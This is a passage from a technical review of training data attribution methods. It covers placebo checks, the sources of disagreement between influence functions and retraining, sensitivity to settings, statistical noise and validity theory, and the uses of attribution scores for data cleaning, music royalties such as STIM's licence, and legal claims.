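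In a test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the trained model clearly affected the scores. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often treat shared words as a sign that it does. For queries that BERT got wrong in this way, the methods should find training pairs with many shared words. The average overlap within a pair was 0.40 in a random sample. It was 0.56 for the ten nearest examples by the cosine of BERT's internal states, and also for those ranked highest by gradient cosine. It was only 0.44 for influence functions, and about 0.40 for embeddings from a model not fine-tuned on this task. The higher values therefore depended on what the fine-tuned model had learned, although no retraining confirmed that those examples had caused the mistakes.

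When retraining results are available, a partial correlation can show whether a score adds anything to word overlap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a method's scores correlate at 0.30 with the measured effects and at 0.50 with BM25, and that BM25 correlates at 0.40 with the effects. The correlation between the scores and the effects, with BM25 held constant, is

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.50 \times 0.40}{\sqrt{(1-0.50^2)(1-0.40^2)}} = 0.13$$

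Most of this method's apparent success would come from word overlap, and BM25 alone would predict the effects better. Models may well learn more from texts that share words with the query, so a correlation with overlap is not in itself a fault. The method is redundant only if its scores predict little beyond what overlap already predicts.

Attribution scores can favor long or short documents. If a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and the gradients of irrelevant tokens point in random directions, the norm of their sum grows with the square root of the number of irrelevant tokens. A 250-token document then has about 4.6 times as much noise in its gradient as a 12-token one, and is more likely to get an extreme score by chance. Averaging over tokens instead gives short documents an advantage, as it did for the one-line distractors in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark.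 Researchers can check for both problems by correlating scores with length, ideally for queries unrelated to the documents.

### Placebo checks

Researchers can test whether attribution scores depend on training by removing the training and checking whether the scores change. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two checks of this kind for methods that explain which parts of an input a model relied on. One replaces the model's parameters with random values, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless in practice.

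Hanawa and colleagues applied the random-parameter check to attribution by scoring the same examples with a trained model and an untrained one. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores should be close to zero. Methods that compare only the raw inputs fail, because their correlation is always exactly 1. Several methods that compare internal states, including all those that combine the states of every layer, also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on some datasets. All five gradient methods passed.

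Pezeshkpour and colleagues repeated the check with BERT. On the sentence-pair task, every method's correlation was within about 0.05 of zero. On the sentiment data, the correlation was −0.30 for influence functions and −0.29 for the gradient dot product, compared with −0.02 for the normalised versions. Even a negative correlation means the scores depend on the untrained model, so these results also suggest that gradient size contaminates the scores.

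A method can pass the check even if its scores from an untrained model are informative. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that scores from models with no training on the target dataset remained informative on a range of tasks, which they present as an advantage for people who can't afford to train a model. This finding is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Hanawa and colleagues found. For example, if a trained model's scores correlate with the true effects at 0.4 and an untrained model's at 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of scores could be anything from −0.75 to 0.99.

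An untrained network can be informative because its gradients already reflect which inputs resemble each other, and training on similar inputs often has similar effects. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) may reward capturing this similarity, since it tests predictions about a training procedure rather than about one finished model. Zhang and colleagues point out that LDS can't evaluate attribution for a specific checkpoint. The LDS obtained with an untrained network is therefore a useful baseline. If a method reaches 0.30 with the trained model and 0.25 with an untrained one, most of its score doesn't depend on what the model learned.

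The other natural placebo is a document that the model never trained on. A researcher could take 2,000 documents from one source, train on a random half, and score all of them. The documents left out contributed nothing to the model, so if their scores look the same as those of the training documents, a high score is no evidence that training on a document had any effect. Embedding similarity and BM25 would fail this test because neither uses the model. Most published placebo checks for attribution seem to use untrained models, and this one may not have been run.

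The result for gradient methods is hard to predict. An influence function gives a document outside the training set a meaningful score, which estimates the effect of adding it. Such documents might score higher than training documents, because the model usually predicts them less well and their gradients are longer. High scores for them would show that the score can't establish whether a document was in the training data, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate task called membership inference. The method could still be good at estimating the effect of a change in the data.

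Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models that are well suited to this check. For each property, they trained two models from the same initial weights, one with the relevant sentences and one without. Scoring those sentences with both models would show how much of each sentence's score depends on the model having trained on it.

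## Where disagreement among methods comes from

Suppose two attribution methods score the same thousand documents for the same query, and their scores have a correlation of 0.2. At least five things could explain this. The methods may estimate different quantities, or one may estimate its own quantity badly. Both sets of scores may contain a lot of random error. One method may use a poor setting, such as too little damping. Or the methods may agree about the few documents that matter, which a correlation over all thousand can hide. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, averaging over more seeds reduces random error but doesn't correct a method that estimates the wrong quantity.

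### Five gaps between retraining and an influence function

Bae and colleagues traced the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining by turning one procedure into the other a step at a time. They trained a network and did this for each of 20 randomly drawn training examples.

1. Retrain from the original initial weights without the example.
2. Instead, continue training the finished network without the example.
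3. Add a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters, which is what damping amounts to in an influence function.
4. Keep the penalty, but replace the training loss with one that the finished network already minimises. This gives the PBRF.
5. Replace the network in the PBRF with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
6. Estimate the solution to step 5 with LiSSA, an iterative method that avoids inverting the curvature matrix.

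Comparing each result with the next isolates one cause of disagreement. The table gives the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. These distances can be compared only within a row, because the scale of the outputs differs between rows.

| Network and data | Fresh or continued training | Damping | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
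| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

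Fresh training, damping and non-convergence accounted for most of the disagreement. Linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. AlexNet and the language model were exceptions. AlexNet's damping gap was smaller than its solver error, and the language model's linearisation error was about a sixth of its damping gap. Bae and colleagues call the three larger quantities gaps instead of errors because they are differences between the answers to different questions. For logistic regression, the questions have the same answer, so all the gaps disappear.

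The distances are good evidence that differences in target matter more than numerical mistakes, but they don't show how much each gap changes a ranking. If continued training raises an output by the same amount whichever example is missing, the distance can be large even though the ranking of examples for that query stays the same. The gap between fresh and continued training may also be partly due to chance, because Bae and colleagues retrained only once per example.

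They also tested a remedy for non-convergence, a control run of further training like the one in Wei and colleagues' definition of sensitivity. With this control, the linear correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on a small regression dataset about building energy use. Most of the disagreement with continued training therefore came from the extra training, not from removing the example.

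The sizes of the gaps depend on choices researchers make for other reasons. In a network trained on a tenth of MNIST, training for longer narrowed the non-convergence gap, and wider layers reduced the linearisation error. Stronger weight decay reduced every source of disagreement. Stronger damping lowered the linearisation and solver errors but widened the damping gap, so the influence function more accurately estimated a quantity that was further from the result of retraining.

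### When differentiating through training gives the same answer

Unrolled differentiation covers the whole training run, so it seems to have a different target from an influence function, which looks only at the end. The theorem that Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved links the two after long training, and the update rule for the derivative shows why. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to down-weighting the example. Averaged over the random choice of batches, and up to a constant factor, each step of stochastic gradient descent updates it by

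$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta_t\,(H r_t - g)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H$ is the Hessian and $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss. The derivative stops changing when $Hr = g$, so that $r = H^{-1}g$, which is the parameter change in the influence-function formula.

The proof requires training to converge quickly to a local minimum, and the step sizes to shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that training can't stall before reaching that minimum. The example's gradient must also have no component along directions in which the loss is flat at the minimum, or the derivative grows without limit. Even when these conditions hold, the derivative can still have a component in the flat directions, left over from earlier training steps, that the influence function does not include.

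On the concrete-strength data, the two methods' predictions eventually correlated at about 0.9, and smaller step sizes brought them closer together. The missing component hardly mattered because the query's gradient lay almost entirely outside the flat directions. We should therefore expect the two methods to disagree after a short fine-tuning run, but disagreement after long training on a simple task would suggest a mistake in the code.

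This result complicates Bae and colleagues' explanation. Unrolled differentiation follows a run from its initial weights, so an influence function can also approximate the response of a freshly trained model. The large gap between fresh and continued training then needs another explanation. It probably arises because the theorem describes a tiny change in an example's weight, whereas Bae and colleagues removed the example completely, which can move training to another minimum.

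### Errors in the curvature

Methods with the same target can still differ in how they simplify the Hessian. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much each simplification lowers the LDS. They used 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and networks small enough that they could compute the exact matrix. To calculate the LDS for each design, they trained about 5,000 models, on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each.

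The simplifications were applied one after another. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but omits the curvature of the network itself. The next version also omits interactions between layers. EK-FAC then represents each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices and measures the curvature along each resulting direction. Its predecessor, K-FAC, uses the same directions but estimates the curvature along them by assuming that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs.

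The table shows how much of the total damage each of these steps causes in an eight-layer network. Matrix error measures how far each approximate inverse is from undoing the true Hessian.

| Simplification | Share of matrix error, 10 passes through the data | Share of lost LDS, 10 passes | Share of matrix error, 1,000 passes | Share of lost LDS, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
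| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Two small matrices per layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Guessed steepness (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS, which Hong and colleagues present as a reason to keep improving them. In their results, however, the size of a matrix error was a poor guide to its effect on attribution. Early in training, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the lost LDS. After 1,000 passes the different matrices gave similar results, so the last column shows shares of a smaller loss.

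Hong and colleagues trace most of the matrix error to K-FAC's inaccurate estimates of steepness. This matters little to people who already use EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues did for their language models. For them, ignoring interactions between layers seems to matter more, at least in deep networks trained for a long time. The experiments used only simple networks with up to eight layers, so it is unknown whether this holds for language models.

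Hong and colleagues also discarded every direction with curvature below 0.0001, and didn't test other cut-offs. The choice could matter, because Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions are essential to good scores. When they restricted influence functions to high-curvature directions, the LDS dropped substantially.

Low-curvature directions are also the ones that an iterative solver reaches last. Wang and colleagues show that stopping a solver such as LiSSA after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as extra damping of

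$$\frac{1}{\alpha J}$$

When a solver runs for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1, the hidden damping is 0.01. If the researcher set the damping to 0.0001, the calculation uses about a hundred times as much. Two laboratories could report the same damping and get different rankings because one stopped its solver earlier. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using EK-FAC to speed up the solver, which then usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

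The large gains that Wang and colleagues got from more accurate solving are compatible with the tiny solver errors that Bae and colleagues measured, because the two groups started from different approximations. Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and averaged five repetitions, which made the solver error small. Wang and colleagues were improving on EK-FAC, whose error doesn't shrink with longer runs and which makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers. Approximation error can therefore be large in the calculations people have enough compute to run, even when it is negligible in a more careful one.

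### A formula for the wrong optimiser

Most methods that follow the training run assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each parameter's step. The usual formulas don't account for how removing an example changes those averages and, through them, later steps that don't include the example.

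Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version that accounts for AdamW and compared it with the standard one. To evaluate both, they removed an example from a single update, repeated the rest of the training run exactly, and measured the effect. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
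|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

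Matching the formula to the optimiser helped in every case, and for the language models it raised the correlation by 74 to 102%. The learning rate mattered at least as much. Even with the correct formula, the correlation for the convolutional network fell from 0.79 to 0.09 as the learning rate rose a hundredfold. Most of the remaining error came from assuming that each change in the parameters is small enough to treat its effect as linear. This assumption is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate over training.

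Because of this accumulation, scores for examples seen early in training are less accurate than scores for those seen late. A method that uses only the final model doesn't have this pattern, so the two methods could disagree more about early examples than late ones, even if they are equally accurate on average. Researchers could check this by correlating the disagreement with each example's position in the run. Deng and colleagues also offer a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true size of the error.

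The experiment is less informative about ordinary leave-one-out effects. If a model sees an example in five passes through the data, removing it from one update leaves it in the other four. The high correlations for GPT-2 are also with the effect on one particular run, and that effect contains almost no random error.

### Settings that the user chooses

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* measured how much the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of common methods depends on settings such as damping, the dimension of the projected gradients and the checkpoint. The tests used image classifiers and GPT-2, with 50 retrained models for each task. For an influence function computed with the conjugate gradient method, increasing the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

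The best settings varied between tasks. A checkpoint from the fifth pass through the data worked best for a small network on MNIST but poorly for a larger network on two classes of CIFAR-10. Using a later checkpoint sometimes lowered the LDS, which is surprising because influence function theory assumes that training has converged. The paper leaves this as an open question.

The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK's LDS could fall when they kept longer projected gradients, although these retain more information. The new experiments suggest that damping is the reason. Longer gradients make the matrix in TRAK's formula harder to invert reliably, so they need more damping, and TRAK's default is zero. Longer gradients gave better scores once the damping was tuned, so a comparison that varied only the length would have led to the wrong conclusion.

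Default settings can create disagreement between versions of a single method. The study took its defaults from the original papers, which set the damping to 0.00001 for an influence function with an explicitly inverted matrix, 0.001 for one computed with LiSSA and 0.01 for one computed with conjugate gradients. Damping also affects the quantity being estimated, so the three versions would have differed somewhat even without numerical error.

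To choose the damping without retraining, the paper proposes a rule that needs only the trained model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the query's output, $F$ an approximation of the curvature built from the training gradients, and $\lambda$ the damping. The rule computes

$$\xi_\lambda = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = g^{\top}(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F g$$

This indicator can't exceed 1, and it approaches 1 when the damping is strong enough to swamp differences in curvature. The user picks the damping for which the indicator averages 0.5 over a set of queries. Targets of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In tests with influence functions and TRAK, the damping chosen this way worked much better than none and was often close to the best value. However, the rule is designed to produce a high LDS, so predicting a different quantity, such as the effect of removing one document, may require other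 settings.

### Random error on both sides

All the sources so far are systematic and would remain if researchers averaged over any number of seeds. Random error in both sets of scores attenuates the correlation between them. If methods A and B have reliabilities $R_A$ and $R_B$, and their errors are independent, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Two methods with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 that measure the same thing would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.55$. If the observed correlation were 0.40, the corrected value would be 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73, so there would still be some real disagreement, but much less than the raw correlation indicates.

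Averaging over $k$ seeds raises a reliability of $R$ to $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$. With five seeds, two methods with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 reach 0.83 and 0.88, and the highest possible correlation between their scores rises from 0.55 to 0.86. If random error alone keeps the observed correlation low, it should rise as the formula predicts when the researcher adds seeds. If it levels off at 0.4 instead, the methods really do disagree.

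Wang and colleagues found that averaging scores across runs often raised the LDS of their accurate influence functions from about 0.5 to 0.6, so part of the error in a single model's scores was random. Averaging improved EK-FAC scores less, possibly because EK-FAC makes similar errors in every run, which averaging can't remove.

The formula requires scores from separate training runs so that their errors are independent. It also treats all variation between seeds as noise. But some of that variation reflects real differences between models, so averaging across seeds would remove information that someone investigating a particular model needs.

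### Agreement that a correlation can miss

Most training examples have almost no effect on most queries, but a rank correlation gives the order of these examples as much weight as the order of the few that matter. Suppose two methods score 10,000 training examples, and both give the same ten a score of 1. The other 9,990 scores are noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, independent between the methods.

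| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the two lists of top ten examples | 100% |
| Linear (Pearson) correlation | 0.91 |
| Rank (Spearman) correlation | 0.003 |

The methods seem to agree perfectly if a reader looks only at the top ten, but seem unrelated if the reader looks only at the rank correlation. The linear correlation isn't a reliable alternative, because it depends on the size of the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the linear correlation would drop to 0.09, even though the top ten would stay the same.

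Two methods can have a rank correlation of almost exactly 1 and share none of their top ten examples. This happens when each method's top ten are in places 11 to 20 on the other's list and all the other places match.

In real comparisons, the measured agreement also depends on the choice of correlation statistic. When Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining from scratch, the linear correlation for VGG13, an image network, was 0.45 and the rank correlation was −0.07. For a simpler network, the linear correlation was −0.55 and the rank correlation was 0.01. A few extreme values probably determined the linear correlation in both cases.

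Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement on 1,000 random documents, and a random sample will usually contain few of the documents that matter most for a given query. Their low rank correlations may therefore come largely from comparing scores close to zero. The same objection applies to the pairwise comparisons in which they found more agreement, since those pairs were also random. Reporting a correlation along with the overlap between the methods' top ten or top hundred documents in the full dataset would answer this objection.

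### When disagreement is informative

Researchers have had the same argument about methods that explain a prediction by scoring parts of the input, such as the words in a sentence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey argues that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, because each method defines importance differently. For example, a method has to specify what it means for a word to be absent and which input to compare the real one with. On this view, disagreement is informative only between methods that share these choices.

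The argument also applies to two influence functions with different damping, or to a leave-one-out score and a Shapley value. If two methods have different targets, a low correlation between them is no evidence that either is inaccurate. But people who use attribution usually have a particular question, such as what would happen if they retrained without a publisher's articles. If two reliable methods give very different rankings, at most one of them can be a good answer to that question. The disagreement is then a useful warning, though it doesn't show which method is unsuitable.

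Different definitions of training data attribution should give the same answer in some cases. For a regularised logistic regression trained to convergence, Bae and colleagues found no measurable gap between retraining and an influence function, and unrolled differentiation converges exactly to the influence function. A researcher can first run two methods on such a model. If the methods disagree, the cause must be an approximation, a setting or an error in the code. If they agree on this model but disagree on a neural network, it becomes more likely that they are estimating different quantities.

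### Measuring the sources together

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, divides the variation in scores among several sources, whereas ordinary reliability treats all random error as one quantity. An examination board might have several markers grade every pupil's answers to several questions on several days, then estimate how much of the variation comes from the markers, the questions and the days. The results show whether the board should hire more markers or set more questions.

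For attribution, the training examples correspond to the pupils. A researcher could train ten models with different seeds, save three checkpoints from each, and score 1,000 training examples for 50 queries with three methods. This would produce 4,500 sets of scores from only ten training runs. The researcher would rescale each set to the same mean and variance, then estimate how much of the variation between examples comes from each source. The shares below are invented.

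| Source of variation between examples | What it would mean | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all queries and methods | Some examples matter for everything, or all the methods share a bias | 0.05 |
| Depends on the query | The methods agree about what matters for this query | 0.15 |
| Depends on the method | A method favours some examples whatever the query, such as those with large gradients | 0.25 |
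| Depends on the method and query together | The methods disagree about this query because of targets, approximations or settings | 0.15 |
| Changes with the seed | Random error, or real differences between models | 0.30 |
| Changes with the checkpoint | The scores depend on when the researcher saved the model | 0.10 |

With these shares, two methods that score the same query with separate seeds and checkpoints would correlate at 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. Averaging over ten seeds would reduce the seed's share from 0.30 to 0.03 and raise the correlation to 0.20 / 0.73 ≈ 0.27. Even an unlimited number of seeds would raise it only to 0.29. Correcting each method's preference for certain examples, perhaps by normalising the gradients, would work better.

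The design can't separate targets from approximations unless the researcher includes exact calculations among the methods, such as the PBRF or exact unrolled differentiation on a small network. Damping could be another factor. The results also depend on which methods the researcher picks, because three gradient methods would show less variation than one gradient method, one embedding method and BM25. A few extreme scores can dominate a variance, so repeating the analysis with ranks would be sensible.

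It is unclear whether anyone has run this analysis on attribution scores, although the data for a small version may already exist. In a study of noise, Nguyen and colleagues varied the method, seed, checkpoint and query together, but they pooled the runs and checkpoints instead of estimating how much of the variance came from each factor.

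## Uses of the scores and the consequences of error

Most people want attribution scores so they can act on them, perhaps by deleting a document, paying a songwriter or suing a developer. Acting on a wrong score harms someone, often someone other than the person who calculated it. Specialists in educational measurement have debated since the late 1980s whether such harm bears on a test's validity.

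### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), counts the social consequences of using a test as part of the evidence about its validity. He thinks a harmful consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the test, such as leaving out part of the subject or demanding irrelevant reading skill. He treats any harm to a pupil who gets low marks because they know little mathematics as a problem of social policy.

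James Popham, an education researcher, called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept in the title of a 1997 article. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), argues for separating the meaning of scores from their use. Whether scores in a biology examination reflect mastery of biology is a separate question from whether a state should use them to award high school diplomas. Evidence that the examination covers the syllabus doesn't show that pupils who fail should be denied a diploma, nor does evidence that the requirement keeps pupils in school show that the examination measures biology. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single combined judgement that Messick's definition calls for.

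Cizek allows that consequences occasionally reveal a fault in a test. In an experiment described by the psychologist Robert Guion, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The men, whose arms were longer on average, were too cramped to work quickly. Their higher failure rate showed that the test measured arm length as well as packing speed.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) leave consequences out of their account of validity altogether in *The concept of validity*. Their causal theory requires the attribute being measured to produce the differences in scores, so they want validation to study how it does so. For the same reason, they consider correlations with other attributes much less important than most theorists do.

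The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) takes a position close to Messick's. Its first chapter, *Validity*, accepts evidence about consequences only when they can be traced to a source of invalidity. Suppose an employment test leads to different hiring rates for two groups. If the groups differ in a skill that the job requires, the difference alone doesn't count against the test. If the test requires sophisticated reading and the job doesn't, the interpretation of the scores is invalid, even if they correlate with job performance. A committee is revising the 2014 edition.

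In *The great validity debate*, Newton and Baird (2016) introduced a journal issue in which the main camps replied to one another. They found no disagreement that somebody has to evaluate whether a use is appropriate, but the camps disagreed about whether the word "validity" should cover that evaluation. Shepard (2016) thinks it should, because people always design a test for a purpose and should organise the research around particular uses.

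The views differ in practice, though less than this suggests. Suppose a royalty society pays songwriters in proportion to attribution scores, and three of the songwriters get almost nothing.

- The first writes short songs, and the method gives higher scores to long recordings. Every camp would find fault with the score. Borsboom and colleagues would get there by studying how length affects it, without needing to look at the payments.
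- The second wrote songs that had little effect on the model. Every camp would call this a question of policy, and the society might still decide to pay.
- The third wrote a song that appears in the training data in forty near-identical versions, so deleting one changes nothing. For Cizek, the score is a valid measure of the effect of deletion, and the society has to justify paying by it. For Messick and the *Standards*, the answer depends on what the society said the scores mean. If it told writers that the scores show what the model learned from their songs, the scores leave out part of that, and the harm counts against their validity.

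The *Standards* is most useful for deciding who has to provide the evidence. It describes a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The test's developer has to show that the scores measure readiness, and the district has to show that its policy is sound. It may not be, because the children with low scores might benefit most from attending. Anyone who interprets a score in a new way has to justify that interpretation. By this rule, researchers who show that a method predicts the results of retraining on random halves of a dataset haven't shown that it can divide royalties. A society that adopts the method for royalties has to provide that evidence.

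### Four inferences from a score to a decision

The last step in Kane's chain of inferences goes from the quantity measured to a decision. The table shows that step for four uses of the scores. A false positive here is an example that scores as influential but isn't, and a false negative is an example that is influential but doesn't score as influential.

| Use | Inference | Property it needs most | Who loses from a false positive | Who loses from a false negative |
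|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning or selecting data | These examples make the model worse, so training without them will improve it | Correct top ranks | Users who needed what the deleted examples taught | The developer and its users, who keep the bad data |
| Paying contributors | This work did twice as much as that one, so its owner should get twice as much | A meaningful unit and sum | The other contributors | The contributor |
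| Supporting a legal claim | This particular work changed the model, so its owner has a claim | Reliability for one example | The developer | The owner |
| Tracing unwanted behaviour | These documents taught the model the behaviour, so removing them will weaken it | Correct sign | Users who relied on the removed documents | People harmed by the behaviour |

### Cleaning and selecting data

A developer who wants to delete the worst 1% of a dataset needs scores that rank those examples first, and the order of the other 99% hardly matters. Several methods are good at finding deliberately mislabelled examples, but when bad examples are rare, even an effective detector can flag mostly good data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 examples are bad, and a method flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Deleting everything it flags would remove 900 bad examples and 4,950 good ones, so about 85% of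 the deletions would be mistakes.

Losing 5% of the good data at random would probably do little damage. But these errors may not be random, because methods that are sensitive to gradient size tend to pick out unusual examples. A correct sentence in a rare dialect can look much like a mislabelled one. Removing such sentences might make the model worse for speakers of that dialect even if its average accuracy rises, and a developer who checks only the average wouldn't notice.

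Still, this is the easiest of the four uses to validate, because the developer can test the decision directly. The developer can train one model on the cleaned data and another on the original data with the same number of examples removed at random, then compare the two on the tasks and groups of users that matter. If someone runs this comparison before permanently discarding any data, even a poorly supported method can do little lasting harm.

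Schoenegger and Roth argue that two methods are interchangeable for data selection if they agree on which of two documents is more influential, even if they don't agree on a full ranking. That standard seems too generous when a developer keeps only a small part of the data. If the developer keeps the top 1%, only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs contain a document that it keeps, so agreement on random pairs is mostly agreement about documents that neither method would select.

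### Dividing money among contributors

Music royalties are the clearest case of attribution moving from research into contracts. In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, launched a licence for AI companies. Its business development head told Euronews (2025) that the companies would pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, and that artists would also receive an "upfront value" when a company trains on their works. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs.

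STIM divides the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence. Payment for generated music goes to the particular works that attribution identifies as influences on the output. The AI company must use an attribution provider such as Sureel to analyse what its service generates, and at first it must submit these analyses monthly so that STIM can evaluate the technology.

CISAC's launch statement, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, says confidently that the system can trace each output to the human works that influenced it. STIM's explanation for its members is more cautious. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and includes a fallback rule. If attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM divides the money according to how the service used the works in its training data. This design is sensible because the equal shares don't depend on attribution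 and the fallback limits the damage if attribution fails.

In Canada, the royalty society SOCAN, which has more than 200,000 members, made a similar agreement with the company Musical AI in July 2026. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) describes an attribution engine that isolates the influence of each source recording or composition and produces a report for calculating royalties. Creators must opt in. The title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) indicates that payment will come later.

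To see what random error does to such a system, suppose that a thousand contributors all had the same true influence of 1, and that their scores vary around 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The highest tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the hundred contributors with the highest scores average

$$1 + 0.5 \times 1.755 \approx 1.88$$

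The top hundred contributors are a tenth of the total, but they receive about 19% of a pool divided by score. The lowest hundred have an average score of 0.12 and receive about 1.2%. If the pool is $1 million, everyone deserves $1,000, but the top hundred get about $1,880 each and the bottom hundred about $120. Across all contributors, a fifth of the money goes to the wrong people. About 23 contributors have negative scores, and the society has to decide whether to pay them nothing or charge them.

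The scores have zero reliability, because none of their spread comes from true differences between contributors. Checking the total paid would not reveal this, since the payments still add up to exactly $1 million. The scores also look informative because they vary widely across contributors.

If the errors are independent, averaging four sets of scores lowers the top tenth's share to 14%, and averaging 25 lowers it to 12%. Monthly payments would average out in the same way over a year or two. But if the method favours certain works for an irrelevant reason, such as their length, the same people gain every month and the share stays at 19%. Monthly data can reveal random error, because random differences fade as the months accumulate. Differences that last could be bias or real influence, and it would take retraining experiments to find out which.

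Dividing revenue in proportion to the scores also requires a score of 2 to mean twice as much influence as a score of 1. The linear datamodeling score compares only ranks, so a method can do well on it without having this property. An error that multiplies every score by the same factor cancels out when the society divides one pool, but not if the factor changes from one generated song to the next. Suppose two generated songs earn the same revenue. On the first, writers A and B score 3 and 1, and on the second they score 100 and 300. If the society divides the revenue song by song, each writer gets half of the total. If it adds the scores first, A has 103 and B has 301, so B gets about 75%. Differences of scale like this occur, for example, in the CIFAR-10 comparison of MAGE and SPELL.

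The unit must also remain meaningful when scores are added together. If payments were based on leave-one-out effects, the owners of duplicated works would receive nothing, whereas other definitions would split the credit between them. The society has to choose a definition before it can call any payment an error.

The AI company has the best access to the model and could do the most to improve the scores, but it has little financial reason to. If it pays a fixed share of its revenue, an error only moves money from one songwriter to another, and the songwriters who lose money can't inspect the model.

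### Evidence about a single work

A legal claim depends more on a single score than any other use does. Suppose a novelist wants to show that one book played a part in training a model. The novelist would first have to show that the developer trained on the book. Neither similarity scores nor influence functions can establish this, since both can be high for texts outside the training set. The developer's records of its training data would be much better evidence.

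If everyone accepts that a book was in the training data, the next step is to show that it affected the model. Leave-one-out retraining is noisy, so a score for one book from one run is weak evidence without an error estimate. Searching a large catalogue for strong cases increases the risk of false positives. If a publisher scores 10,000 books that had no effect, and treats any score more than two standard deviations above zero as proof of influence, about 230 will pass by chance.

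Claims by groups are on much firmer ground. In the sample-size calculation for leave-one-out retraining, an effect of 0.001 against a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs required 39,200 training runs in each group. Suppose instead that a publisher asks about 100 books together, each with an effect of 0.001 in the same direction. If the effects add up, the total is 0.1, and the same formula gives

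$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.05^2}{0.1^2} \approx 4$$

A real test would need a few more, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that is poor for such small numbers. Still, a class of authors could in principle get a clear answer about their books as a whole, though no member could get one about their own. Dividing the damages among the members would raise all the problems of payment by score again.

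Almost no claimant could retrain a large model even eight times, and only the developer has the training data. The developer is therefore best placed to produce the strongest evidence, but that evidence might hurt its own case. A court would also have to decide whether influence without copying is legally relevant.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour

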